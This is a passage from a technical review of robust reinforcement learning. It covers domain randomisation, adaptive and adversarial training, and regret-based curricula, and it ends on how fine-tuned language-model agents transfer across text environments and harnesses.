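Suppose that the maximum push is half the cart's weight, so that no policy can balance the cart on a slope steeper than 30 degrees, and that slopes are uniformly distributed up to some steeper maximum in either direction. A policy that balances the cart on every feasible slope then succeeds in a share of episodes equal to 30 divided by that maximum. With α = 0.9 the range can grow to 33 degrees, and with α = 0.5 it can grow to 60, at which point half of the training episodes are infeasible. In the experiment, the policies learned to balance the cart on all the feasible slopes whatever the value of α,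 so a low α wasted episodes but did no other harm.

A low α even helped on simulated walking robots. Tiboni and colleagues compared values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and found that 0.9 kept the ranges too narrow for the policy to cope well outside them. They used 0.5 in all their main experiments.

### How DORAEMON can lose performance

The definition of success determines how much of its score the policy has to keep. On the simulated benchmarks, Tiboni and colleagues counted an episode as a success if its total reward passed roughly 80 per cent of what a narrowly trained policy earns in the nominal environment. When they tried three thresholds on a one-legged hopping robot, the median reward fell about as far as each threshold allowed, which let the ranges widen. DORAEMON therefore isn't designed to recover the last 20 per cent. A designer who needs that performance has to set a higher threshold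 and accept narrower ranges, and should also track the score in the nominal environment, because the constraint doesn't protect it separately.

Training for longer can also make the policy worse. On two of the six benchmarks, a two-legged walker and a swimmer, the share of all environments that the policy could handle rose and then fell. Tiboni and colleagues suspect that very hard or infeasible environments destabilised training. They also suggest that when the method shifts back to easier environments, the policy may forget how to handle the ones it no longer trains on. To address this, they tested policies over the full range of environments during training and kept the best one.

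The same decline appeared in their most realistic task, in which a robot arm pushes a box whose centre of mass is off to one side. They randomised 17 parameters, and the best policy came from an intermediate stage, before the distribution was almost uniform. On the real arm, ten networks trained with DORAEMON succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, compared with 8 for networks trained with ADR and 4 for those trained without randomisation. The ten networks trained on the full ranges from the start never succeeded.

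An older method came closest, with 14 successes, and a difference of four could easily be chance. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) starts with a range that deliberately includes impossible environments, then shifts probability towards those where the policy earns high rewards. A penalty stops the distribution from collapsing onto a few easy cases. For the hopping robot's torso size, a range from −0.1 to 0.2 shrank to between 0.0015 and 0.09, close to the range where ordinary training can find a working policy. But for friction, the method kept negative values, which no real floor has. A designer still has to judge whether an environment is realistic, because high reward shows only that a policy can solve it. The method also needs extra test episodes across the whole starting range for each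 update to the distribution.

### Identifying the environment from experience

Gradual widening helps a policy learn, but if two environments call for different actions, the policy still has to find out which one it is in. Chen and colleagues proved that memory can make the resulting loss small when every mistake is reversible. Akkaya and colleagues built their policy around an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a list of numbers from one time step to the next and updates it with each observation. They never trained it explicitly to estimate the cube's size or the friction, but it could earn higher rewards by storing such information, and they tested whether it did.

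In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand flipped the cube up to 50 times. The first flip took longest, and the average time then fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds. The averages include only trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the hard environments would drop out along the way and make the later flips look faster. The researchers then interfered after the tenth and thirtieth flips:

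- When they erased the memory, the next flip took longer and the times then recovered, although nothing about the cube or the hand had changed.
- When they redrew the physical parameters and left the memory alone, flips slowed down and the hand also failed more often than after an erased memory. Outdated information seems to have been worse than none.
- When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then became rarer. The policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start, and neither matched an intact hand.

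Failures were most common in the first few flips. This fits the theoretical concern about permanent mistakes, since a policy that drops the cube while still identifying it can't use what it has learned.

The researchers also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was near chance at the start of a trial and over 80 per cent within seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50 to 60 per cent, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly. On the block task, accuracy for size after 4.8 seconds was 68 per cent for the small ADR policy and 83 per cent for the XL one. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that varied training teaches a policy to identify its environment, though here too the policies with wider ranges had trained for longer.

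### A second network for the hidden parameters

A recurrent policy has to learn from reward alone both what to remember and how to act on it. Rapid motor adaptation, a method first used on walking robots, separates these two tasks. *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Qi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a four-fingered hand that spins an object on its fingertips without cameras or touch sensors.

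In the first stage, the simulator provides nine numbers that describe the object, including its position, size, mass and friction. An encoder network compresses them into eight numbers for the policy, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together. The real hand can't measure these properties, so the second stage freezes the policy and trains another network to estimate the eight compressed numbers from the last 1.5 seconds of joint positions and commands. For instance, if a finger moves less than commanded, the object may be heavy. The correct eight numbers are known at every step in simulation, so the second network learns an ordinary prediction task, which is much easier than learning from reward. On the real hand, this network updates its estimate continuously.

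The researchers compared this with several alternatives in simulation. The scores measure how fast the object turned in the intended direction, averaged over five training runs. The wider range includes more extreme physical values and adds spheres and cubes, while training used only cylinders.

| Information the policy uses about the object | Score, training range | Score, wider range |
|---|---|---|
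| True properties, compressed | 234 | 165 |
| Compressed properties, estimated continuously | 222 | 161 |
| Only the last three steps, with plain domain randomisation | 176 | 141 |
| Exact properties, estimated continuously | 174 | 133 |
| Compressed properties, estimated once at the start | 91 | 55 |
| None, replaying a recorded movement | 44 | 22 |

Not knowing the object's properties reduced the score by 58 points on the training range, and adaptation recovered 46 of them, or about four fifths. The exact share is uncertain because scores varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of over 20 points for the main methods. The comparison also doesn't show how much performance is lost by training for robustness, since even the policy given the true properties had trained on many objects, and Qi and colleagues don't report a score for a policy trained and tested on a single object.

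Estimating exact values worked no better than plain randomisation. Qi and colleagues argue that exact values are hard to infer and unnecessary. For example, mass and friction may affect the fingers in similar ways, in which case the policy needs only an estimate of how hard to grip.

The difference was larger on the real hand. In trials of up to 30 seconds, the adaptive policy turned six heavy objects, including fruit and a baseball, by an average of 24 radians (almost four full turns), compared with 10 for plain randomisation, and was less likely to drop them. With six irregular objects, including a shuttlecock and a cube, the figures were 19 and 7 radians. Plain randomisation had produced the same slow, careful movement for every object, the kind of over-caution that lowers peak performance. The adaptive policy still failed when a finger touched the object in a bad place, which it could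 not sense, and when objects were narrower than about 4 centimetres.

The two-stage method would also fail to teach the car on the uncertain road to take a safe first lap. In the first stage the car would know the grip limit, so it would always drive at exactly that speed. On an unknown road, a network trained to minimise its squared error would start by estimating the limit at the average, 10, and the car would slide off half the roads before it had learned anything. A recurrent policy trained directly on reward could learn the safe first lap. Rapid motor adaptation is therefore best suited to tasks in which early mistakes do little damage, or in which ordinary movements reveal the parameters quickly.

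### When memory does not help

Extra observations can make the best policy harder to find, although in theory they can't make it worse, because it could ignore them. Qi and colleagues gave their plain domain randomisation policy a longer history without the second stage. It scored 176 with three time steps, 141 with ten and only 43 with twenty. An LSTM scored 94 with twenty steps, which was still worse than no added memory. By contrast, the separate estimator improved slightly as its history grew, from 216 with ten steps to 222 with thirty.

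These results are compatible with those of Akkaya and colleagues, whose LSTM had far more training. The two teams also trained their LSTMs differently. In the Rubik's cube project, the reward-predicting critic received the exact state of the simulation, while the policy received only noisy measurements. Tiboni and colleagues found that such extra information for the critic can be decisive. Giving their policies a history sometimes made training worse, and it became really effective only when the critic also received the true parameters. The real robot doesn't use the critic, so it doesn't have to measure those parameters after training.

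In drone racing, added information made little difference. Ferede and colleagues tried giving their network a history of its actions, a history of its states and even the drone's true parameters, but none of these produced a clear gain. The result for the true parameters is the most informative, because no memory could identify the drone better than that. The current state, which includes the speed of every rotor, may be enough for the policy to correct errors as they arise. Alternatively, the best racing line and safety margin may be much the same for all the drones in the training range, or the network may have been too small, or its training too short, to use the extra inputs.

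This suggests that, before building memory into an agent, designers can run a simple test by comparing a policy trained with the true parameters to one trained without them. Qi and colleagues' hand gained 58 points when given the true properties, so there was performance for an estimator to recover. If the gain is close to zero even after long training, memory is unlikely to help, and the designer should look for other causes of the lost performance, such as ranges that are too wide.

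### Changes in appearance

Varying only the colours lowers performance in practice, although a fully trained policy should lose nothing from it. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart using images as input. Agents that saw random background colours learned more slowly than those that always saw white, and they also ended with lower scores when the backgrounds covered half of all possible colours. In a car-racing game with every colour allowed, the randomised agents failed to learn.

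Their alternative is to train on one appearance only and add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary reinforcement learning loss + λ × the average of ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖².

Here s is an image from the nominal environment, s′ is the same scene in another colour, f gives the activations of the network's last hidden layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent learns the task from s alone. The penalty pushes the network to represent both images the same way, and because the action depends on that representation, the agent acts similarly on both.

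With this penalty, agents learned to balance the pole about as quickly as agents trained only on white, and they kept high scores across the other colours. In the racing game, they did well on both the original and recoloured backgrounds. These results are unusually direct evidence that robustness need not lower peak performance, because they come from comparing both kinds of agent in the nominal environment.

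The penalty's effect depends on where in the network it applies. Others had proposed penalising differences in the network's final output, which is closer to penalising different behaviour. When Slaoui and colleagues tried this on the pole, a stronger penalty made scores more consistent across colours but interfered with learning the task. Penalising differences in the hidden layer avoided that trade-off, perhaps because the final layer can then learn from reward alone.

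Slaoui and colleagues also proved a bound on how much an agent's score can differ between two appearances of the environment. The bound is proportional to K, the most that the agent's action probabilities can change for a given change in the image. A small K makes scores consistent but not necessarily high. An agent that ignores its input has K = 0 and may score badly everywhere, so the penalty has to accompany the ordinary loss.

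The penalty only covers visual changes that the agent sees in training. When trained on the lighter colours and tested on progressively darker greys, both the penalised and the randomised agents did badly on the dark ones. The penalty would also be unsuitable for any visual change that should affect the agent's action. If shiny floors are slippery, a robot trained to represent shiny and dull floors identically can't slow down just for the shiny ones.

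### Requirements and failures of each method

| Method | What it needs | What it can recover | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic domain randomisation | A calibrated starting point, two success thresholds and many episodes at the boundaries | Learning that stalls when wide ranges are fixed from the start | Widens slowly when there are many parameters, and can't vary effects the simulator lacks |
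| DORAEMON | A definition of success, a success rate α and limits for each parameter | The same, without extra test episodes to set the ranges | Lets scores fall to the success threshold, and can decline late in training as infeasible environments enter |
| Recurrent policy | Parameters that stay fixed for a while, long training and preferably a critic with the true state | Speed lost because the policy doesn't know its environment | Can be hard to train, and makes most of its mistakes before it has identified the environment |
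| Rapid motor adaptation | True parameters in simulation, and sensors that reveal their effects | About four fifths of the score lost to unknown object properties in the hand experiment | Doesn't learn to be careful while its estimate is still poor |
| Penalty on visual features | Pairs of images that show the same scene in different appearances | Normal learning speed and nominal score | Fails on appearances outside the training range, and hides visual cues that should change the action |

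## Training for the average case or for the worst case

Automatic domain randomisation and DORAEMON change which environments an agent trains in, and memory changes what it can learn about them, but the agent still usually learns to maximise its average score. Good scores in common environments can therefore make up for failures in rare ones. Designers can instead train the agent to maximise its worst-case score or minimise its maximum regret. Regret is the gap between the agent's score in an environment and the best score any policy could achieve there.

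### Three objectives for one car

The car on the uncertain road shows how these objectives differ. It scores its speed v, or 0 if v exceeds the grip limit g. Suppose g is equally likely to take any value from 5 to 15, and the car can't measure it.

At any speed v from 5 to 15, the car stays on the road with probability (15 − v)/10, so its average score is v(15 − v)/10. This is highest at v = 7.5, where it equals 5.625. The best speed for the worst case is v = 5, because the car then scores 5 on every road, while at any higher speed it scores 0 on some road.

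The regret on a given road is g minus the car's score, because a driver who knew g would drive at exactly g. If the car stays on the road, the regret is g − v, which is at most 15 − v. If it slides off, the regret is g, which can be as high as just below v. For speeds above 5, the maximum regret is therefore the larger of 15 − v and v. It is smallest where the two are equal, at v = 7.5.

| Speed | Score at g = 10 | Average score | Worst score | Maximum regret | Roads it slides off |
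|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.625 | 0 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 50% |

If the nominal road has g = 10, training for the worst case lowers peak performance by half, and training for the average lowers it by a quarter. The average and regret objectives agree here only because every grip value is equally likely. Changing the roads separates them:

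| Roads | Best average | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| g from 5 to 15, all equally likely | v = 7.5 | v = 5 | v = 7.5 |
| The same range, but 90% of roads have g above 10 | v = 10 | v = 5 | v = 7.5 |
| g from 1 to 15, all equally likely | v = 7.5 | v = 1 | v = 7.5 |
| g from 5 to 25, all equally likely | v = 12.5 | v = 5 | v = 12.5 |

In the second row, grip is spread evenly within each half of the range. The speed with the highest average score is then 10. It scores 9 on average, but an agent driving at that speed slides off every road with g below 10, which a team tracking only the average might not notice.

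The worst-case speed depends only on the most slippery road in the range, and the regret speed depends only on the road with the most grip. How common each road is affects neither speed. A designer who sets one end of the range carelessly can therefore spoil one objective without affecting the other.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard formal model of worst-case training is the robust Markov decision process. For each state and action it has a whole set of possible distributions over next states, called the uncertainty set, instead of just one, and it scores a policy by its expected reward under the least favourable of them. The value Q of taking action a in state s is then

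Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the minimum, over all p in the set, of E_p[V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and V(s′) is the value of the next state.

This equation assumes that the least favourable distribution can be chosen separately for every state and action. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, note that the problem is NP-hard without some such restriction, so most methods make this assumption. However, it can make a policy too cautious. If the length of a pole is uncertain, for example, the agent has to guard against the pole being long at one moment and short at the next, even though no real pole changes length this way.

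In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019), Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues built worst-case training into a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Their robust agent acts only in the nominal environment. For each step it takes, the simulator also computes the next state in three versions of the task, such as three pole lengths, and the agent learns from the one with the lowest value. A "soft-robust" agent learns from the average of the three values instead.

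Agents were trained on nine simulated control tasks, with 30,000 episodes per run and five runs each, and tested on three unseen settings per task. The robust agent scored higher than the ordinary one on all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent scored higher than the ordinary one on eight, but never higher than the robust agent.

Mankowitz and colleagues ran further tests on two of the tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. Both kinds of robust agent were competitive with the ordinary agent in the nominal environment, so robustness reduced performance there only a little, if at all. The robust agent also kept more of its score as the task moved further from nominal. Tripling the ordinary agent's training didn't improve its performance and sometimes made it worse.

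The robust agents also did much better than domain randomisation on these two tasks. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the adversarial objective, but the soft-robust agent, which averages over the same three versions, beat domain randomisation too, so the objective may not be the whole explanation. Part of the gap could arise because the randomised agent collected experience in all three versions and the soft-robust agent only in the nominal one. Three fixed versions are also a very sparse form of domain randomisation.

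The choice of nominal environment also mattered. In the main tests, it was always the smallest of the three perturbations. When the researchers instead used the middle or largest pole length for the cart task, which was closer to the test lengths, all the agents performed about equally well. Robust training may thus add little when the nominal environment resembles the conditions the agent will face.

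### How much caution to train in

A badly chosen uncertainty set lowers performance even under conditions it covers. Mankowitz and colleagues tested the cart on poles of 2.0 to 2.3 metres and varied the length of the longest pole in the training set. When that pole was 3.5 metres long, the robust agent's score dropped, probably because it had been trained for poles unlike those in the test. It still did better than the ordinary agent.

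The bounds for linear-quadratic control suggest that an agent should be able to gain a little robustness against an adversary with little loss of performance in the nominal environment. Zhang and colleagues use this when tuning their method. They train only in the nominal environment and subtract a penalty from the value of each action. The penalty is larger when a small change in the physics would greatly change the value of the next state, and a coefficient sets its strength. They raise the coefficient until performance in the nominal environment starts to drop.

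They tested each policy at 20 values of a physical parameter. The score at each value was the return that the policy beat in 90 per cent of episodes, and they averaged these scores over the range. The maximum was 1,000. On a four-legged walking task, their best version raised the score under varied friction from 684 to 970. But on a standing task for a two-legged robot, the score under varied joint damping fell from 607 to 515, so making a policy more robust to some changes can make it less robust to others.

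They also ran each policy 50 times on a real four-legged robot. The robot could stand up using the policy trained with the penalty, but not using the one trained without it. In walking, the penalised policy moved all the robot's legs but still did much worse than in simulation, while the other policy hardly moved any.

### Training against a learned adversary

Another approach trains a second network, the adversary, to make the agent fail. At every step, the adversary observes the same state as the agent and adds its own push to the agent's action. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Both networks learn at the same time. Ideally they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The agent is then guaranteed at least its equilibrium score, whatever pushes the adversary makes.

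In practice, the agent may learn to beat only the adversary it trains with. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may topple once the wind stops. The robot needs to train with wind from both sides to be prepared for either.

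Their solution is to train several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. If the agent adapts too closely to one, another can exploit it. They compared training against one, three and five adversaries with domain randomisation and ordinary training, using three simulated robots and ten training runs per method. The scores below are average rewards. "Training ranges" means the ranges of mass and friction that the randomised policy trained on, and "held-out" means eight new combinations of friction on different parts of the body.

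| Robot and test | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, training ranges | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah, training ranges | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| Half-Cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
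| Ant, training ranges | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against a single adversary gave little or no benefit in four of the six tests. Agents trained this way scored well against their own adversary but very badly against adversaries from other runs, whereas agents trained against three generally avoided this drop. On Hopper, held-out scores rose with the number of adversaries up to three and then tended to fall, possibly because each adversary got less training.

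Domain randomisation did best on Hopper and Ant, although the adversaries could only alter the robot's actions, and this may not reproduce the effects of a change in mass or friction. On Half-Cheetah, domain randomisation did far worse than ordinary training, even within the ranges it had trained on. The policy had learned to run well at low friction but ran badly elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest this happened because domain randomisation maximises average performance, which lets a policy favour some conditions over others.

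But that can't explain why its average was lower than the ordinary policy's on the same ranges. The policy with the best average would have scored at least 5,659 there, so training must have failed to find it. Vinitsky and colleagues also partly blame training difficulties. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 times the standard value to 0.5–1.5 times, domain randomisation became the most robust method. Choosing a better range may sometimes be a simpler fix than changing the training objective.

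The scores in these experiments are averages over altered robots, so they don't measure how much performance an agent loses on the standard robot when it is trained for robustness. For Half-Cheetah and Ant, the friction ranges even exclude the standard value.

The final training reward is also a poor measure of an adversarially trained agent, because a high reward may only mean that the adversary was weak. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose their training settings using a fixed set of altered environments, and designers who use adversaries should do the same.

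### Environments that no policy can solve

An adversary that controls the environment can easily win by making the task impossible. The agent then learns nothing useful, or learns to give up. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* with a small grid of safe squares surrounded by lava. The adversary hides a goal, and the agent loses 1 point per step until it finds the goal or reaches the 20-step limit. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a 15-point penalty, even if the goal is there.

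Under worst-case training, the adversary always hid the goal in the lava, so the agent learned to jump into the lava at once, because the penalty for this was smaller than for a full episode of searching without success. Domain randomisation produced the same behaviour, since most of the possible goals were in lava.

In their method, FARR, the designer sets a threshold λ, and an environment counts as feasible if the best policy for it would score at least λ. The adversary receives a large penalty whenever it chooses an infeasible environment, so it looks for the hardest feasible ones. For the car with g from 1 to 15, setting λ = 5 would exclude the roads with g below 5 and raise the worst-case speed from 1 to 5.

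In the lava world, FARR had the best worst-case score among feasible goals. Training by regret led to mostly reachable goals, but in proportions that left the agent weaker in the worst case. Lanier and colleagues then tested the methods on three simulated robots, using three values of λ for each and an adversary that set the distribution of horizontal forces on the body. Ordinary worst-case training consistently failed. FARR did well throughout, while domain randomisation and regret matched it only at some values of λ.

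FARR takes a lot of computation because nobody knows in advance which environments are feasible. Lanier and colleagues trained a separate policy on each candidate environment to test whether the policy could reach λ. If that policy trains badly in a solvable environment, FARR will wrongly exclude the environment. They also searched for candidates at random, which may not work well with many parameters, and they leave a more efficient search to future work.

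### Choosing environments by regret

Using regret filters out impossible environments without the need for a threshold. If no policy can score above zero in an environment, the best possible score and the agent's score are both zero, so the regret is zero and there is no reason to train there. Regret is also zero in environments the agent has already mastered, so there is no reason to train there either.

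*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which trains three networks. A generator designs an environment, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt it. The antagonist's score minus the protagonist's estimates regret. The generator and the antagonist are trained to increase this difference, and the protagonist is trained to reduce it. The generator is therefore rewarded for designing tasks that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, and these become harder as the protagonist improves. The resulting agents did better in difficult new environments than agents trained by domain randomisation or against a worst-case adversary.

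Prioritised level replay replaces the generator with random search. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes its robust version:

1. Keep a list of the K levels with the highest estimated regret so far.
2. At the start of each episode, choose with probability p to replay a level from the list. Favour levels with high regret, and levels whose estimates are old, since the policy has changed in the meantime.
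3. Otherwise draw a new random level, let the agent play it, and estimate its regret. Add it to the list if the estimate is high enough.
4. Update the policy only on replayed levels.

The last step distinguishes the robust version from the original method, which also trained on the new levels. According to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), the original had no robustness guarantee. The robust version guarantees that, at a Nash equilibrium, the agent's policy has the smallest possible maximum regret.

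That guarantee assumes the method knows the true regret, which would require the best policy for every level. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes two common substitutes. Positive value loss measures how far results exceed the critic's predictions, and maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. Both can be badly wrong. Suppose a maze has an exit but the agent has never found it. Its highest score is 0 and the critic predicts 0, so the estimated regret is 0, the same as for a maze with no exit. One lucky episode can cause the opposite error by keeping the estimate high on a level where the agent has nothing left to learn.

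Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret. *TRACED* (2025) adds a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what the environment will do next. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing estimates miss challenging levels, especially in large environments, and proposes one that identifies more of them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels that the agent solves only some of the time, instead of estimating regret. Success rate is easier to measure than regret, but selecting levels this way doesn't directly target the worst case.

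Even if regret is computed exactly, the objective limits only its maximum. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that an agent may therefore have room to improve on other levels but no incentive to do so. Suppose some of the car's roads had signs giving their grip limit. The car could drive at the limit on those roads and lose nothing. If it drove at half the limit there, it would lose at most 7.5, which is no more than it has to risk on roads without signs, so both policies would score the same under the objective. The paper's remedy is to fix the policy's behaviour on the levels with the highest regret, minimise the maximum regret on the rest, and repeat.

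Training by regret doesn't necessarily lower peak performance. Samvelyan's method MAESTRO selects both levels and opponents by regret in two-player games. Its agents played on four laser-tag levels and three racing tracks, none of which they had seen before, and beat specialists that had trained on those levels alone for the same number of updates. The agents were compared head-to-head, though, so a specialist could lose because it had overfitted to its training opponents, even if it had learned the track better.

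### Which objective to use

Averaging suits an agent that will run many times under conditions whose frequencies the designer knows, as long as the score reflects what failures really cost. For the car with g from 5 to 15, suppose that sliding off costs c points instead of scoring 0. The average becomes

[v(15 − v) − c(v − 5)]/10,

and for c up to 5 the best speed is (15 − c)/2. With c = 2 the car should drive at 6.5 and will slide off 15 per cent of roads. With c = 5 or more it should drive at 5, exactly as in worst-case training. If a designer is tempted to train for the worst case because crashes are expensive, it may be enough to put the true cost of a crash into the reward.

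This doesn't work when the frequencies are unknown, or when someone may choose the conditions to make the agent fail. Worst-case training is then the better choice if a failure would be unacceptable, but the designer has to trust that every environment in the range is realistic and solvable, since the hardest one will determine the policy. If the designer can't check this but can state a minimum acceptable score, a feasibility threshold like FARR's is a reasonable substitute.

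The case for regret is strongest when the designer trusts neither the frequencies nor the limits of the range, and the only harm from a failure is the lost reward. Samvelyan prefers it to the average because it guards against doing very well in some environments and failing badly in others. But regret isn't a safety objective, and it is the wrong measure if a crash injures someone. At v = 7.5 the car slides off every road with g below 7.5, yet each of these crashes adds only modest regret because even a perfect driver would have scored little there.

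Vinitsky and colleagues describe an intermediate method, EPOpt, which trains on the average over only the worst-scoring share of environments. If the car averages over its worst 75 per cent of roads, the best speed is 6.25 and the car slides off one road in eight. If it averages over the worst half or less, the best speed is 5. A designer who is unsure how cautious to be can train policies at several settings and compare how much nominal score each one loses and how many failures it avoids.

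## Fine-tuning a language-model agent in one environment or several

A robot controller or game agent usually starts as a random network, so all its robustness has to come from training. A language model already has some skill in almost any environment that people can describe in text. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models scores between 27 and 67 per cent in five different text environments before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it in one of them could lower its scores in the other four, so a designer has to check how much of the model's existing skill remains.

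*TSRL* (2026) measures forgetting as the score on earlier tasks after fine-tuning minus the score before it, so a negative number means the model got worse at those tasks. The price of robustness instead compares a specialist, fine-tuned in one environment, with a model fine-tuned in several.

### Several attempts at each task

The most common algorithm for reinforcement fine-tuning of agents is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It repeats four steps:

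1. Give the model a task and let it make G separate attempts. The attempts differ because the model samples its words at random.
2. Score each attempt, usually from 0 for failure to 1 for success.
3. Compare each score R with the others in its group by calculating the attempt's advantage, A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
4. Adjust the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

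Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The group's average replaces PPO's critic.

The last step maximises the average over the group of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A) − β·KL,

where ρ is the attempt's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Once a good attempt has become 1+ε times as likely, making it likelier still gains nothing, which keeps each update small. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually the one before fine-tuning, and β sets how strongly the algorithm penalises moving away from it.

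If all eight attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. GRPO therefore depends on the starting model's skills. If a model solves a task 2.3 per cent of the time, only about one in six groups of eight attempts will contain a success.

Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tasks from TextCraft, a crafting game. Training on hard tasks alone raised its average success rate on unseen hard tasks to 42 per cent. Training on only easy tasks raised it to 49 per cent, and training on easy tasks first and then hard ones raised it to 53 per cent.

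### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the 3B and 7B models in five environments. In WebShop the agent searches for a product and buys it, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. They trained a specialist in each environment and tested it in all five, averaging its score over eight attempts at each test task. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, while the other three give credit only for complete success.

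The specialists improved enormously in their own environments. On WebShop, the 3B model's score rose from 15.3 to 87.9. Averaged over the five environments, the gain was 51 points for the 3B models and 41 for the 7B models. In unseen environments, the average gains were only 3.3 and 3.4 points. The full results for the 7B model show how much these small averages conceal:

| Fine-tuned on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
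|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The score rose in 15 of the 20 unseen combinations and fell in five. The largest gain came from training on SearchQA and testing on WebShop. The original model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, whereas the model trained on SearchQA had learned to search for the key details.

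Trained agents generalised much better to harder tasks in the same environment than to new environments. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The environments differ in the knowledge they require, the commands they accept and the feedback they give after mistakes. ALFWorld, for instance, returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid command, which gives little help to an agent that hasn't trained there. Training in other environments usually did little to improve the 7B model's performance in ALFWorld.

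### Dependence on the interface

The worst result in the table is the BabyAI specialist's score on WebShop, which fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI's interface, which lists the possible actions at every step. They conclude that the agent came to depend on this list, reasoned less about long tasks, and failed to produce valid actions in environments without one.

This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training on BabyAI with the list removed, and the 3B model behaved differently. After training on BabyAI, its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Dependence on the list may still explain the ALFWorld result, since ALFWorld doesn't supply a list either, but it can't be the only influence on transfer.

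A more controlled test varies the interface and keeps the tasks the same. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent's harness, the software through which a model receives instructions, calls tools and sees results. They made three versions of each of five components, giving 243 possible harnesses. The components were the system prompt, the tool interface, the format of observations, the management of earlier text, and the prescribed workflow. They trained one agent on the standard harness and another on 18 harnesses, chosen so that any two versions of different components appeared together in exactly two harnesses.

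| Training of a 30-billion-parameter model | Standard harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code, an outside harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The narrowly trained agent scored almost 12 points lower when the harness changed, although the tasks were of the same kind. Training on varied harnesses removed nearly all of that loss on the unseen combinations, but lowered peak performance by 0.2 points. Bai and colleagues aimed to give both agents the same amount of training, so the robust agent's result doesn't seem to depend on a longer run. However, they measured the drop in peak performance for only one model on one benchmark.

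The choice of harnesses mattered more than their number. With a 4B model and a fixed training budget, training on one harness gave a score of 37.3 per cent on unseen combinations of components. Three harnesses that together covered every version of every component gave 48.8 per cent, about the same as 18 random ones (47.9), while a balanced set of 18 gave 52.8. Training on all 243 gave a lower score than training on the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. The model may have had too little practice on each one.

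### One model for five environments

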